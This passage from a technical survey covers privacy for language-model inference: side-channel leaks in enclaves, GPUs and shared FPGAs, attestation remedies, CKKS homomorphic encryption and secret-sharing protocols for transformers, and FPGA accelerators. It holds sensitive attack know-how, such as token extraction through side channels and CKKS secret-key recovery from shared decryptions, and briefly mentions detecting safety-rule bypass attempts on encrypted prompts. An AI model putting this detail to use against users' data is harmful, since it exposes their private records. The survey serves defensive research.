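This matters for language models because some of their memory accesses depend on the text. Before a model processes a prompt, the software looks up each piece of a word in a table, so the entries it reads correspond to the words. Some serving systems also skip weights that hardly affect the current token, so the weights they read depend on that token. *SparSEEty* (2026) uses side channels to extract tokens from systems that skip weights. An ordinary dense model reads all its weights for every token, so it should not leak tokens this way.

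Repeated ciphertexts can expose a model as well as a key. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in Unmitigated Risk's timeline, used them to recover the model's weights. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a May 2026 survey, reported that nobody had systematically studied leaks from attention or the KV cache inside enclaves. SparSEEty, published three months later, fills only a small part of this gap.

Chip makers leave it to software developers to prevent such leaks. AMD's *TDXRay* calls the techniques known and out of scope, and recommends constant-time code. Cryptographers have written such code for decades, but few people have written language-model software that way. *OTRO* (2026) proposes hiding the table lookups with oblivious RAM, which shuffles stored data and adds extra reads so that the access pattern reveals nothing. The extra reads take time, though the table is far smaller than the model.

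When a cloud company divides a GPU into partitions for different customers, information can leak between them. *PAGE404* (2026) studies newer designs such as NVIDIA's GH200, in which the hardware automatically moves memory pages between CPU and GPU. A program on one partition could identify which of ten GPU programs was running on a neighbouring partition, with 94% accuracy when those ten programs used ordinary system memory. Two cooperating programs could also pass each other 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings. Partitioning is a separate feature from confidential mode, and the study did not recover prompts or weights.

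### Power sensors on a shared FPGA

Two circuits on one FPGA share a power supply even if no wire connects them. When one circuit draws more power, the voltage drops slightly and the other runs a little more slowly. A customer can use ordinary FPGA logic to build a sensor that measures this delay, and so spy on another customer's circuit without touching the board.

In October 2026, Etim, Erol and Szefer used such a sensor to reconstruct images from an accelerator on the same chip (*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*). They worked with colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, whereas earlier sensors of this type had recovered only greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. The sensor used less than 7% of the chip's logic.

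The signal mainly reflects how many 1s appear in the binary form of each pixel. This count is a crude measure of brightness, since 127 and 128 are nearly the same shade but 127 has seven 1s and 128 has one. Etim and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers on pictures made only of these counts, so that an attacker could learn what a photograph showed without recovering its pixel values.

Etim and colleagues also produced recognisable colour images, but under an assumption more generous to the attacker, that the signal follows brightness itself. If the accelerator handles red, green and blue together, the attacker gets only a grey image, and a second model estimates the colours. They acknowledge that some of the detail in the result is therefore invented.

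The laboratory conditions favoured the attacker. The victim circuit computed only one filter of a network's first layer. The researchers slowed it to 25 megahertz, amplified its power signal and took about a million readings for each image. Nothing else ran on the chip, and the attacker knew the circuit's design and when it started. The experiment shows that the information leaks, but gives little idea of how much an attacker could recover from a busy accelerator at full speed.

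Commercial clouds do not currently allow this kind of sharing. Amazon gives each FPGA in its F1 and F2 services to one customer at a time, so another customer cannot place a sensor beside the victim. Researchers are developing ways to share FPGAs because many sit partly idle, and the attack would become relevant if clouds adopted them. Even with a single customer, the chip also contains the cloud company's own shell, where a dishonest operator could in principle hide a sensor, although Etim and colleagues did not test this.

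Their attempted defence, which replaced each pixel with a similar value that has a different number of 1s in binary, did not work. It reduced the accuracy of the victim's model more than the attacker's, and an attacker who retrained on altered images regained accuracy. Encrypting the FPGA's external memory, as ShEF does, would not help either, because the circuit must decrypt the image before computing on it.

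### From the laboratory to a guarded data centre

Defenders of confidential computing argue that an attack on a server on a workbench is weak evidence that the same attack would work in a large data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's buildings as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to smuggle in a board, fit it to a running server and collect the data, and several people would probably notice. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argues that no provider would order staff to steal from customers because one whistleblower could destroy the business. On this view, enclaves are meant to make theft by the operator risky and hard to conceal rather than impossible.

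The opposing argument is that the guards work for the cloud company, and customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust that company. KU Leuven says that a maintenance worker with brief access to the motherboard could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. An attacker can carry out Fabricked and Mior without entering the building. A government might also compel the operator to cooperate in secret. The essay cites more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023, but it describes these as demands for records, and forcing a provider to tamper with a server would go well beyond that.

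Guards also cannot protect customers from a key stolen elsewhere. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a cloud machine. When the essay appeared, an ordinary TDX report from Google Cloud did not show that the machine belonged to Google. The essay's author says anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own TDX server and produce a report that looked the same.

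The practical risk from the laboratory attacks therefore depends on the attacker and on what the customer checks. If the hospital fears outside criminals and can confirm that its server is in a well-guarded building, the memory-bus attacks add little risk. If it cannot confirm the location, the attacks make attestation unreliable wherever the real server is. If it fears the cloud company itself, the laboratory conditions are realistic, since the company controls the building and the operating system and has all the time it needs. This is consistent with ANSSI's judgement about hostile administrators.

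### Remedies and what they cost

A complete fix for the memory-bus attacks needs new chips that change the ciphertext at every write and can detect old data. This would increase memory traffic by at least about 27% with 64-byte blocks. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such hardware.

The quicker remedies let customers verify who controls the machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, a cloud company or other organisation signs a certificate for the identification number of each chip it owns. The customer checks the usual attestation report, then confirms that the chip number in the report matches a certificate. This added about 5 milliseconds in a prototype. The organisation can withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a server or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker.

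| Proof of who runs the machine | Enclaves covered | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | About 5 milliseconds, and a prototype so far |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | SGX, TDX | Owners must sign and distribute certificates |
| AMD's provider keys | SEV-SNP | Meant for cloud providers registered with AMD |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Confidential virtual machines | 300–550 milliseconds, and trust in a separate security chip or its virtual version |
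| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several | Members must verify each machine, for example by visiting it |

Sakurai compares these schemes and favours his own, but the differences in speed hardly matter, because even 550 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds that attestation with online services already takes. Whom the customer must trust matters more. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties a virtual machine to a known data centre through a security chip that may itself have flaws. The alliance spreads the decision among several organisations but has to inspect machines one by one.

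All of these schemes stop an attacker from passing off a server at home as one in a data centre, but they don't stop the data centre's owner from attacking its own servers. Blockchain projects have accepted this limit. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so.

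## Private inference and training by software cryptography alone

When a server computes with homomorphic encryption, its owner and anyone tapping its memory see only ciphertext. In secure multi-party computation, a tap on one party's machine reveals only a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. Neither method relies on a chip maker's signing keys or a guarded building, but homomorphic encryption makes a language model thousands of times slower, and multi-party computation can require sending gigabytes over the network for each answer.

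### One neural-network layer in CKKS

Most encrypted neural networks use CKKS, a homomorphic scheme from 2017 for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. Suppose the hospital wants a server to multiply a private vector by a matrix of weights. It first packs the vector into a polynomial, usually one with N = 65,536 coefficients, which has room for 32,768 numbers in positions called slots. Encryption works on whole numbers, so the hospital multiplies the data by a large scaling factor Δ, such as 2⁴⁰, and rounds. It then encrypts the resulting polynomial m as a pair (a, b):

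b = −a·s + m + e (mod Q)

Here s is the secret key, a is a random polynomial, e is a small random error, and Q is a very large number called the modulus. Anyone with s can compute a·s + b and get m + e. The error affects only the last digits of the data, which is why the arithmetic is approximate.

The server holds the weights in plain form. It can add or multiply all the slots at once, but only slot by slot, while a matrix product has to combine numbers from different slots. The server therefore arranges the matrix by its diagonals and shifts the data between multiplications. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the vector (5, 6), the diagonals are (1, 4) and (2, 3), and the server computes

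(1, 4) × (5, 6) + (2, 3) × (6, 5) = (5, 24) + (12, 15) = (17, 39)

An n × n matrix needs n − 1 of these shifts, known as rotations. *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard shortcut, which reuses shifted copies and needs about 2(√n − 1) rotations. For the 4,096-wide layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this reduces the number of rotations from 4,095 to 126.

Rotations are slow because they require key switching. Shifting the data also scrambles the key, so the result would decrypt only with a scrambled version of s. The server converts the ciphertext back to s using an evaluation key, which is an encryption of one secret key under another that the hospital supplies in advance. The server learns neither secret key. Multiplying two ciphertexts also requires key switching, because it produces a term containing s². Attention involves such multiplications, since the attention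 queries and keys both come from private data.

The product now carries the scaling factor twice, once from the data and once from the weights. The server rescales it by dividing by Δ, which also makes the modulus smaller by about the same factor. Each multiplication therefore uses up one "level" of the modulus. When no levels remain, the server cannot multiply again until it refreshes the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which has four steps:

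1. The server raises the modulus to its full size. This adds unknown multiples of the old modulus to the hidden data.
2. It moves the polynomial's coefficients into slots, where it can do arithmetic on them.
3. It evaluates a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by the old modulus, which removes the unwanted multiples.
4. It moves the results back from the slots to the coefficients.

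All four steps work on ciphertext and use up many of the levels they restore. With the settings in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapping uses 15 levels and leaves 13 for the neural network.

### The size of ciphertexts and keys

In Kim and colleagues' parameter set, a ciphertext at the highest level has two polynomials of 65,536 coefficients, and each coefficient takes 48 words of four bytes:

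2 × 65,536 × 48 × 4 bytes = 24 MiB

The 32,768 numbers in the ciphertext would take 64 KiB unencrypted at two bytes each, so encryption makes them 384 times larger. The ciphertext shrinks as it loses levels, but at the lowest level it is still about 1 MiB, or 16 times the size of the data. Empty slots make the ratio worse. A single token's vector of 4,096 numbers fills only an eighth of the slots, so its ciphertext at the top level is about 3,000 times larger than the data.

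An evaluation key takes up to 60 MiB, even after a short random seed replaces half of it. Each rotation distance needs its own key, so 100 different distances would need about 6 gigabytes. The server can use fewer keys by repeating short rotations. The user sends the keys only once.

The unencrypted weights also grow, because the server must encode them as polynomials before multiplying them with ciphertexts. Yu, Soto and colleagues put the encoded weights of Llama-3-8B at hundreds of gigabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes in ordinary form. Their encrypted KV cache for 1,024 tokens takes around 17 gigabytes, more than 120 times the roughly 134 megabytes of an ordinary cache. *AEGIS* (2026) describes encoded weights and encrypted intermediate results that outgrow a single GPU's memory as the prompt gets longer.

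Encoding the weights during inference saves memory but takes time. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, adapted an older method to Llama-3-8B and found that preparing weights took 64% of the time spent on matrix products. Their system, Themis, arranges the data so that each encoded weight can be used with several ciphertexts. For one layer's multiplications by weights, this cut preparation time from 30.3 to 1.1 seconds.

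### Polynomials in place of activation functions

CKKS offers only addition and multiplication, which is not enough for a transformer. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needs exponentials and division. Normalisation needs 1/√x, and activation functions such as GELU and SiLU need exponentials. The server approximates each of these with a polynomial over a chosen interval.

The width of the interval largely determines how much computation the approximation needs. A wider interval needs a polynomial of higher degree, and a polynomial of degree d uses about log₂(d + 1) levels, so degree 15 takes four levels and degree 127 takes seven. Language models need wide intervals because a few of their internal values are very large. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, found values above 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, and every slot has to use a polynomial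 whose interval covers the largest value. They put a few fixed, public tokens in front of the prompt to absorb the most extreme values. They also rotated the model's internal coordinates to spread large values over many positions, and merged this rotation into the weights in advance. Together these changes reduced the relevant range from about 2,400 to 6 without retraining the model.

For softmax, Park and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both use an identity that avoids large exponentials:

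softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² ÷ Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

The server can divide the scores by four, compute exponentials over the smaller range, and then square and renormalise twice.

With well-chosen polynomials, the loss of accuracy is small. Park and colleagues simulated the errors on unencrypted data and found that 12 bits of precision left the perplexity of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B unchanged. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At nine bits, the perplexity of Llama-3-8B rose from 6.13 to 6.33. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared encrypted and ordinary runs of BERT-base, a 2018 model that classifies text. Its scores on three tasks were 0.1 to 0.2 points lower under encryption, for example 93.8 instead of 93.9 on film-review sentiment.

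The evidence for larger models is weaker because it comes mostly from running the polynomials without encryption. In Fan and colleagues' test, the polynomials raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 on about 1,000 tokens. The paper's table has placeholders instead of a perplexity for the encrypted run, but three encrypted runs on one prompt produced the expected next token.

Methods that work for BERT can also fail on Llama. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B's perplexity diverged when it used MOAI's polynomials. Yu, Soto and colleagues trace the problem to MOAI's way of computing exponentials, which cannot handle Llama's wide range of scores.

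ROSETTA reduces the need for polynomials by also using TFHE, another homomorphic scheme. TFHE encrypts one number at a time and can look up any function in a table while it bootstraps. This is slow for thousands of values but fast for one, and softmax divides by a single sum. Moving only that division to TFHE cut the time for a softmax over 1,024 scores from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds. An ordinary table gives only about 11 bits of precision, so Yu, Ding and colleagues split the range into four segments with a table for each. Perplexity rose by an average of 1.4% across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 116% for an earlier design that evaluated every such function with a single table.

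Nobody can guarantee that a new prompt will stay within the intervals. Fan and colleagues measured the range of each value on ordinary text and widened it by 20%, but acknowledge that some inputs may still fall outside. The polynomial would then return a meaningless number, and the server could not detect the error because it cannot read the value.

Another option is to change the model. Powerformer, a 2025 system, replaces softmax and normalisation with simpler functions and retrains BERT to use them. Using their own methods, Zhang and colleagues ran this simplified model in 152 seconds per input on an A100, compared with 284 seconds for the original BERT.

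### Encrypted inference on CPUs and GPUs

Early encrypted networks classified small images on CPUs. Kim and colleagues cite an image network that took up to 1,447 seconds, over 30,000 times longer than without encryption. In 2024, *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* estimated that homomorphic encryption slowed language models by nearly six orders of magnitude. In *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) put the slowdown at about four orders of magnitude. The estimates come from different tests, but GPUs could account for most of the difference. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro (2025) ran GPT-2 more than 200 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU, and Yu, Soto and colleagues reported a 158-fold speedup.

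The first system to run a transformer with CKKS alone, NEXUS, reported only the times of separate parts. Zhang and colleagues point out that these left out the work of rearranging data between the parts. THOR followed in 2025 with a complete run of BERT-base in about ten minutes. The most advanced results now involve language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| System | Model | Encrypted input | Hardware | Time | Basis of the figure |
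|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, cited by Zhang and colleagues | BERT-base | 128 tokens | One A100 | 602 s | Whole model |
| MOAI, Zhang and colleagues | BERT-base | 128 tokens | One H200 | 141 s per input | Average over 256 inputs |
| Jayashankar and colleagues, cited by Park and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 134 s | As cited |
| Themis, Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s | All 32 layers |
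| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s for the prompt, then 33 s per token | One layer × 32 |
| Cachemir, Yu, Soto and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 512-token context | One A100 | 97 s per token | Sum of separate timings |
| ROSETTA, Yu, Ding and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 512-token context | One A100 | 311 s, apparently per token | Sum of separate timings |

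Themis is the most complete demonstration on a single GPU, because Fan and colleagues ran all the layers in sequence with the whole prompt encrypted. It used 58.9 GiB of GPU memory. The 366 seconds cover only the prompt and exclude encryption on the user's computer. An unprotected H100 would probably need 10 to 20 milliseconds for the same prompt, so Themis is roughly 20,000 to 40,000 times slower, in line with the survey's estimate.

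MOAI's 141 seconds per input on an H200 is an average over a batch. Each ciphertext holds up to 256 inputs of 128 tokens, and the server processes them together, so a full batch takes about ten hours. A user with a single document would wait that long for the answer. On a 56-core CPU, the average is 9.6 minutes per input, or 41 hours for the batch. THOR handles one input in ten minutes and would be the better choice for a single user, although MOAI processes twice as many inputs per hour on the same A100.

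Park and colleagues get their speed partly by leaving most of the prompt unencrypted. The server processes 3,968 public tokens in the ordinary way and then continues with 128 private ones. This suits a long public document followed by a short confidential question. It suits the hospital poorly, because the hospital has a short public instruction and a long private record. At 33 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would also take 55 minutes, not counting the step of choosing each token from the model's output.

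The Cachemir and ROSETTA papers report conflicting GPU times. Yu, Ding and colleagues report that ROSETTA is 1.6 times faster on an A100 than their own reimplementation of Cachemir, which took 8.2 minutes. Cachemir's paper gives 1.6 minutes for the same model, context length and GPU, which would make Cachemir three times faster than ROSETTA. Both papers give about 4.25 hours per token for Cachemir on CPUs, where ROSETTA takes 2.3 hours, so the discrepancy probably lies in the GPU software. Both papers' GPU times are sums of separately timed operations, and the hundreds of gigabytes of encoded weights would not fit on an A100, so a real run could be slower than either paper reports.

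Bootstrapping takes 74% of MOAI's time on a GPU and 59% of Cachemir's. In Themis it takes only about a fifth of the time for a typical layer, while matrix products take half. Much of the FPGA work aims to speed up bootstrapping, which would therefore help MOAI and Cachemir far more than Themis.

Al Badawi and colleagues count 20 CKKS systems that have run language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Only 20% of the implementations keep the model unmodified and encrypt the whole prompt. They conclude that encrypted inference now works in principle for large models but remains impractical for many uses where a person waits for the answer.

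### Computing on secret shares

Multi-party computation avoids most of this arithmetic by using more communication. In additive secret sharing, one party splits a number into shares that are each random on their own but add up to the number. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the version in which the user holds one share and the model's provider holds the other. Working modulo 100, one party could split 42 into 87 and 55, because their sum, 142, leaves a remainder of 42.

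The two parties can add numbers without communicating. To add 10, which is split into 31 and 79, the first party computes 87 + 31 = 18 and the second computes 55 + 79 = 34, both modulo 100. Their results add up to 52. They can also multiply by a number they both know without communicating.

Multiplying two secrets x and y is harder because the result mixes one party's share of x with the other's share of y. The usual solution starts with shares of two random numbers, p and q, and of their product, all prepared in advance. The parties reveal x − p and y − q to each other, which tells them nothing because p and q are random. They can then compute shares of the product:

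xy = pq + (x − p)q + (y − q)p + (x − p)(y − q)

Each party computes its share of the first three terms from shares it already holds, multiplying by the revealed number where a term includes one. Both parties know the last term, and one of them adds it to its result. Each multiplication uses up one set of random numbers and needs one exchange of messages, or round. Independent multiplications can share a round.

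Comparisons use the most resources because neither party can tell from its own share whether a number is positive, so the two must work through its binary digits together. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) reports that a model predicting whether a drug binds to a protein needs about 435,000 comparisons per prediction when all inputs and weights are secret. Comparing digits this way takes 1,727 rounds, and each server sends 481 megabytes. At 20 milliseconds per round, the servers would spend about 35 seconds waiting for messages.

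Function secret sharing reduces this to 90 rounds and 41.5 megabytes. Each server receives a key for the comparison, applies it to a masked version of the number, and gets a share of the answer without further messages. The keys work only once, so someone has to generate and distribute new ones for every inference. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses this method to run language models across two servers and assumes that a trusted dealer prepares the keys.

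These figures allow a rough estimate for a transformer. With 128 tokens, BERT-base applies GELU to 128 × 3,072 × 12 = 4.7 million secret values. If each value needs only one comparison, and the data sent per comparison matches the drug model's average, each server sends about 5.2 gigabytes with digit-by-digit comparison, or 450 megabytes with function secret sharing. The number of rounds depends on the steps that must run in sequence. Finding the largest of 128 attention scores, which many softmax methods require, takes seven successive comparisons, or 84 over the 12 layers. A full inference therefore needs at least 84 rounds with function secret sharing and several hundred without it. The true figures are probably higher, because this estimate leaves out the exponentials, divisions and matrix products.

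Language models ran under multi-party computation before they ran under CKKS. *PUMA* (2023) reported LLaMA-7B inference "in five minutes". *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 200 seconds for PUMA and 832 seconds for BumbleBee, another 2023 system.

Many systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for everything else. *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system computes a layer. The user encrypts its share of the data and sends it to the server, which adds its own share to the ciphertext and multiplies the sum by the weights. The server then subtracts a random mask and returns the result. The user decrypts this to get one share of the layer's output, and the server keeps the mask as the other share. Finally, the two parties apply the activation function by secret sharing. Ciphertexts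 never need bootstrapping because they last for only one layer.

Network communication then becomes the bottleneck. When Yu, Yu and colleagues added an accelerator for homomorphic encryption to an existing system, inference as a whole became only 1.37 times faster, because sending ciphertexts took most of the remaining time. They packed the results into up to 128 times fewer ciphertexts, and report that inference on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, takes 14.6 seconds.

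A simpler variant, used in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), skips secret sharing. The user decrypts each intermediate result, applies the activation function exactly, and encrypts the output again. This avoids polynomial approximations and bootstrapping, but the user has to stay connected throughout and sees intermediate values that could help someone copy the model.

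### Encrypted training

Training is harder to run under encryption than inference. After the first update, the weights depend on private data, so the server must encrypt them too. Every multiplication by a weight then involves two ciphertexts, and each update uses up levels, so the weights themselves need bootstrapping.

Themis takes 366 seconds to run a forward pass on 128 tokens. A training step also includes a backward pass, so it would take at least three times as long, or about 18 minutes. At that rate, one pass over a million tokens, a small dataset for fine-tuning, would take about 100 days on an H100, even without the extra time that encrypted weights would add.

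Researchers have therefore focused on small models and on LoRA. LoRA's frozen weights can stay unencrypted, so the server has to encrypt only the added weights, often fewer than 1% of the total. Encrypted fine-tuning has so far used transformers about the size of BERT or smaller. No published run appears to have trained a billion-parameter model entirely on encrypted data.

Federated learning is a more practical use, because the central server only has to average the participants' updates. Addition uses no levels in CKKS and requires no communication between the parties in secret sharing. The hospitals would still train on their own unencrypted records, and the cryptography would hide each hospital's update from the server.

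### What the protocols assume

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes the usual assumption in this field, an "honest-but-curious" server that follows the protocol but tries to learn the user's data from what it receives. Systems with two servers also assume that the servers don't collude, since they could recover the data by adding their shares together. The protection would therefore be worthless if one cloud company ran both servers.

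The model gets less protection than the data. In the CKKS systems above, the server holds the weights in plain form, and users can know the model's architecture. FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default. Fan and colleagues also treat the prompt's length and the running time as public, and exclude side channels and denial of service. Encryption also prevents the provider from reading prompts to screen them. *HE-Guardrail* proposes detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules while the prompt is still encrypted.

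CKKS has a particular weakness when users share decrypted results. Decryption computes d = a·s + b, and the server already has a and b. If the user gives the server the exact decrypted polynomial d, the server can write

a·s = d − b (mod Q)

and solve for the secret key s, the only unknown. It could then decrypt everything encrypted under that key. In most other homomorphic schemes, decryption removes the error and returns only the message, so the result gives no such equation. Users of CKKS can protect themselves by adding enough random noise to a result before sharing it. Publishing only the words of a model's answer is much safer than publishing its numerical scores, because the words reveal almost nothing about the last digits.

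A dishonest server could run a cheaper model or invent an answer, and the user could decrypt the result without noticing. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. It then expresses the network as a set of equations and sends each answer with a proof that the answer and the committed weights satisfy those equations.

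Random tests let the user check the proof with far less work than running the model. For example, to check that a matrix C equals A × B, the user can pick a random vector r and compare C·r with A·(B·r). For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, and a wrong C almost always fails the test. Zero-knowledge systems extend the idea so that the user never needs to see the weights.

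Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model, and an ordinary proof of inference does not hide the prompt from the provider. To get both privacy and correctness, the provider would have to prove that it performed the encrypted computation correctly, including all the rotations, key switches and bootstraps. None of the CKKS language-model systems in the table includes such a proof.

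## FPGA engines that speed up homomorphic encryption

An FPGA card can classify a small encrypted image in 1.3 seconds, while one CPU core takes at least five minutes. The fastest FPGA designs run the whole computation on the card. Designs that speed up only the slowest operation make a network only about twice as fast, because the CPU still does everything else. The newest GPUs are faster than both kinds of design, so speed alone doesn't justify choosing an FPGA.

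### Where the time goes

A CKKS modulus can be more than 1,000 bits long, far too wide for any processor's multiplier. Software therefore chooses a few dozen primes of 30 to 60 bits whose product is the modulus, and stores each coefficient as its remainders after division by those primes. Each polynomial becomes a set of polynomials with smaller coefficients, called limbs, one for each prime. The server can add and multiply each limb separately.

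Multiplying two limbs of 65,536 coefficients term by term would take 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, multiplications. The number-theoretic transform (NTT), the modular counterpart of the Fourier transform, avoids this by replacing a polynomial's coefficients with its values at 65,536 fixed points. Multiplying two polynomials in this form takes only one multiplication per point, and an inverse transform recovers the coefficients of the product.

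The transform has 16 stages, because 65,536 is 2¹⁶. Each stage sorts the numbers into pairs and applies a small calculation called a butterfly to each pair (u, v):

u′ = u + ζv (mod q)
v′ = u − ζv (mod q)

Here q is the limb's prime and ζ is a known constant that depends on the pair's position. With q = 17 and ζ = 4, the pair (5, 3) becomes (17, −7), which is (0, 10) modulo 17. One transform takes 16 × 32,768 = 524,288 butterflies.

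Servers normally keep ciphertexts in the transformed form, but key switching forces them to convert back and forth. It has four main steps:

1. The server splits a polynomial into groups of limbs and applies the inverse transform.
2. It extends each group by computing remainders for additional primes, which works only on ordinary coefficients.
3. It transforms the new limbs and multiplies everything by the evaluation key.
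4. It divides out the additional primes, which takes another round of inverse and forward transforms.

*FPGA Acceleration of Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Adaptive Key Switching* (Xu, Adivarahan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that key switching can take 80% of total running time. According to Kim and colleagues' count, transforms make up more than half of the arithmetic in key switching.

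### Plenty of arithmetic, little memory

An FPGA contains thousands of small multiplier blocks, which engineers can combine into modular multipliers of exactly the width they need. The AMD Alveo U280, the data-centre card used in most of these studies, has 9,024 blocks. In Xu and colleagues' design, a 32-bit modular multiplier uses 11 blocks, so the card can fit several hundred multipliers working at once. Engineers can also arrange the on-chip memory so that both numbers in a pair reach their butterfly in the same clock cycle, even if the numbers start thousands of positions apart.

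The U280's main weakness is its 43 megabytes of on-chip memory, which cannot hold even one of the largest evaluation keys. Xu, Kannan and Prasanna (2025) calculate in *FAME* that multiplying two encrypted matrices at a practical security level needs 255 megabytes for the intermediate ciphertexts alone. If these don't fit on the chip, a single key switch can move hundreds of megabytes to and from external memory. The chip does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so once the memory link is at full capacity, adding multipliers does not speed up the computation.

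In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a custom chip, each bootstrapping with conventional algorithms fetched 1.93 GiB from external memory. At the chip's 1,024 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes about 2.0 of the 2.16 milliseconds that bootstrapping needed, so the arithmetic circuits spent most of their time waiting for data.

The U280 has far less arithmetic capacity, so a careful design can avoid being limited by memory. Xu and colleagues keep all intermediate ciphertexts on the chip and stream in the evaluation key in pieces. Arithmetic limits the speed of their design, because the 35-megabyte key takes 0.08 milliseconds to arrive at 460 gigabytes per second, while a whole rotation takes 1.3 milliseconds.

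### Moving only the transforms to an FPGA

Allam, Sanz-González and Spendlhofer (2026), in *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration*, built a transform circuit on an Alveo V80, a newer card than the U280. Each of the transform's 16 stages has its own section of hardware with 16 butterfly units. Numbers enter 32 at a time and flow from one section to the next, and delay lines hold each number until its partner arrives. A limb of 65,536 numbers therefore takes 2,048 clock cycles, or 5.12 microseconds at 400 megahertz. The closest earlier FPGA designs took 8.3 to 10 microseconds.

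The CPU took 615 microseconds per transform, so the circuit alone was 120 times faster. But each limb had to cross PCIe twice. For a single limb, sending the data took 43 microseconds, the circuit took 11, and returning the result took 31. When the CPU sent 33 limbs together, the transfers overlapped and the average fell to 28 microseconds per limb, 22 times faster than the CPU. The circuit was idle for more than four-fifths of that time. Sending the data through the card's own memory was slower, at 99 microseconds per limb.

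In encrypted neural networks, the transforms took about 63% of the CPU's time on average, and the card made them up to 15 times faster. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole program when a share p of the work becomes s times faster:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) = 1 ÷ (0.37 + 0.63/15) ≈ 2.4

Even an infinitely fast transform would give only 2.7. Allam and colleagues measured speedups of 1.8 to 2.1 on six networks, including these four:

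| Network and images | Share of CPU time in transforms | CPU only | CPU and FPGA | Speedup | Limit with instant transforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 56.1% | 1.44 s | 0.80 s | 1.81× | 2.28× |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 393.9 s | 190.8 s | 2.07× | 2.53× |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 319.3 s | 165.8 s | 1.93× | 2.51× |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 76.6% | 560.7 s | 301.0 s | 1.86× | 4.27× |

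For ResNet-20, the time in transforms fell from 238.4 to 15.8 seconds, which alone would have made the network 2.3 times faster. The measured speedup was lower because the rest of the work grew from 155.5 to 175 seconds, possibly because data returning from the card was no longer in the CPU's caches. ResNet-18's speedup fell furthest below its limit. The network spreads its data over up to eight ciphertexts, each with its own CPU thread, and the threads' requests had to queue for one card.

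The comparison also favours the FPGA because the CPU-only run probably used just one of the host's 192 cores, as ResNet-20 uses one ciphertext at a time. Kim and colleagues cite a similar time, 301 seconds, for another ResNet-20 run on a single CPU thread. Limbs are independent, so software could transform many at once on different cores. With perfect scaling, 22 cores would match the FPGA card's speed.

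The design's main strength is that the CPU library can call the circuit wherever it needs a transform, so the same hardware works with different encryption schemes and algorithms. The circuit's results were identical to the CPU's. Keeping limbs on the card between operations would remove much of the PCIe delay, but then the card would also have to perform those operations.

### Running the whole scheme on the card

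HEAX, a 2020 design, sped up basic homomorphic operations on an FPGA but could not bootstrap. FAB and Poseidon, both from 2023, added bootstrapping, so an FPGA could run a deep network without sending data back to the user or the CPU. HEAP, from 2024, does parts of bootstrapping in parallel. In 2026, Xu and colleagues presented a design that uses polynomials of 65,536 coefficients with 128-bit security. They matched its main parameters to FAB's.

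The adaptive design's contribution is to support two methods of key switching. The standard method extends each group of limbs to every prime in use, which can be more than 50. A newer method, KLSS, extends it to a small separate set of 62-bit primes, so it needs far fewer transforms. However, the card has room for only 256 of the wider multipliers that these primes need, compared with 512 of the 32-bit ones. KLSS is therefore faster only while a ciphertext has many levels left, so the design changes to the standard method when few remain.

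| Design | Hardware | Rotations per second | Bootstrapping | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | V100 GPU | 392 | 328 ms | Not given |
| FAB | U280, 300 MHz | 636 | 92.4 ms | Not given |
| Poseidon | U280, 450 MHz | 302 | Not given | 2.67 s |
| Xu and colleagues, standard method | U280, 300 MHz | Not given | 91.9 ms | 2.72 s |
| Xu and colleagues, KLSS | U280, 300 MHz | Not given | 50.2 ms | 1.67 s |
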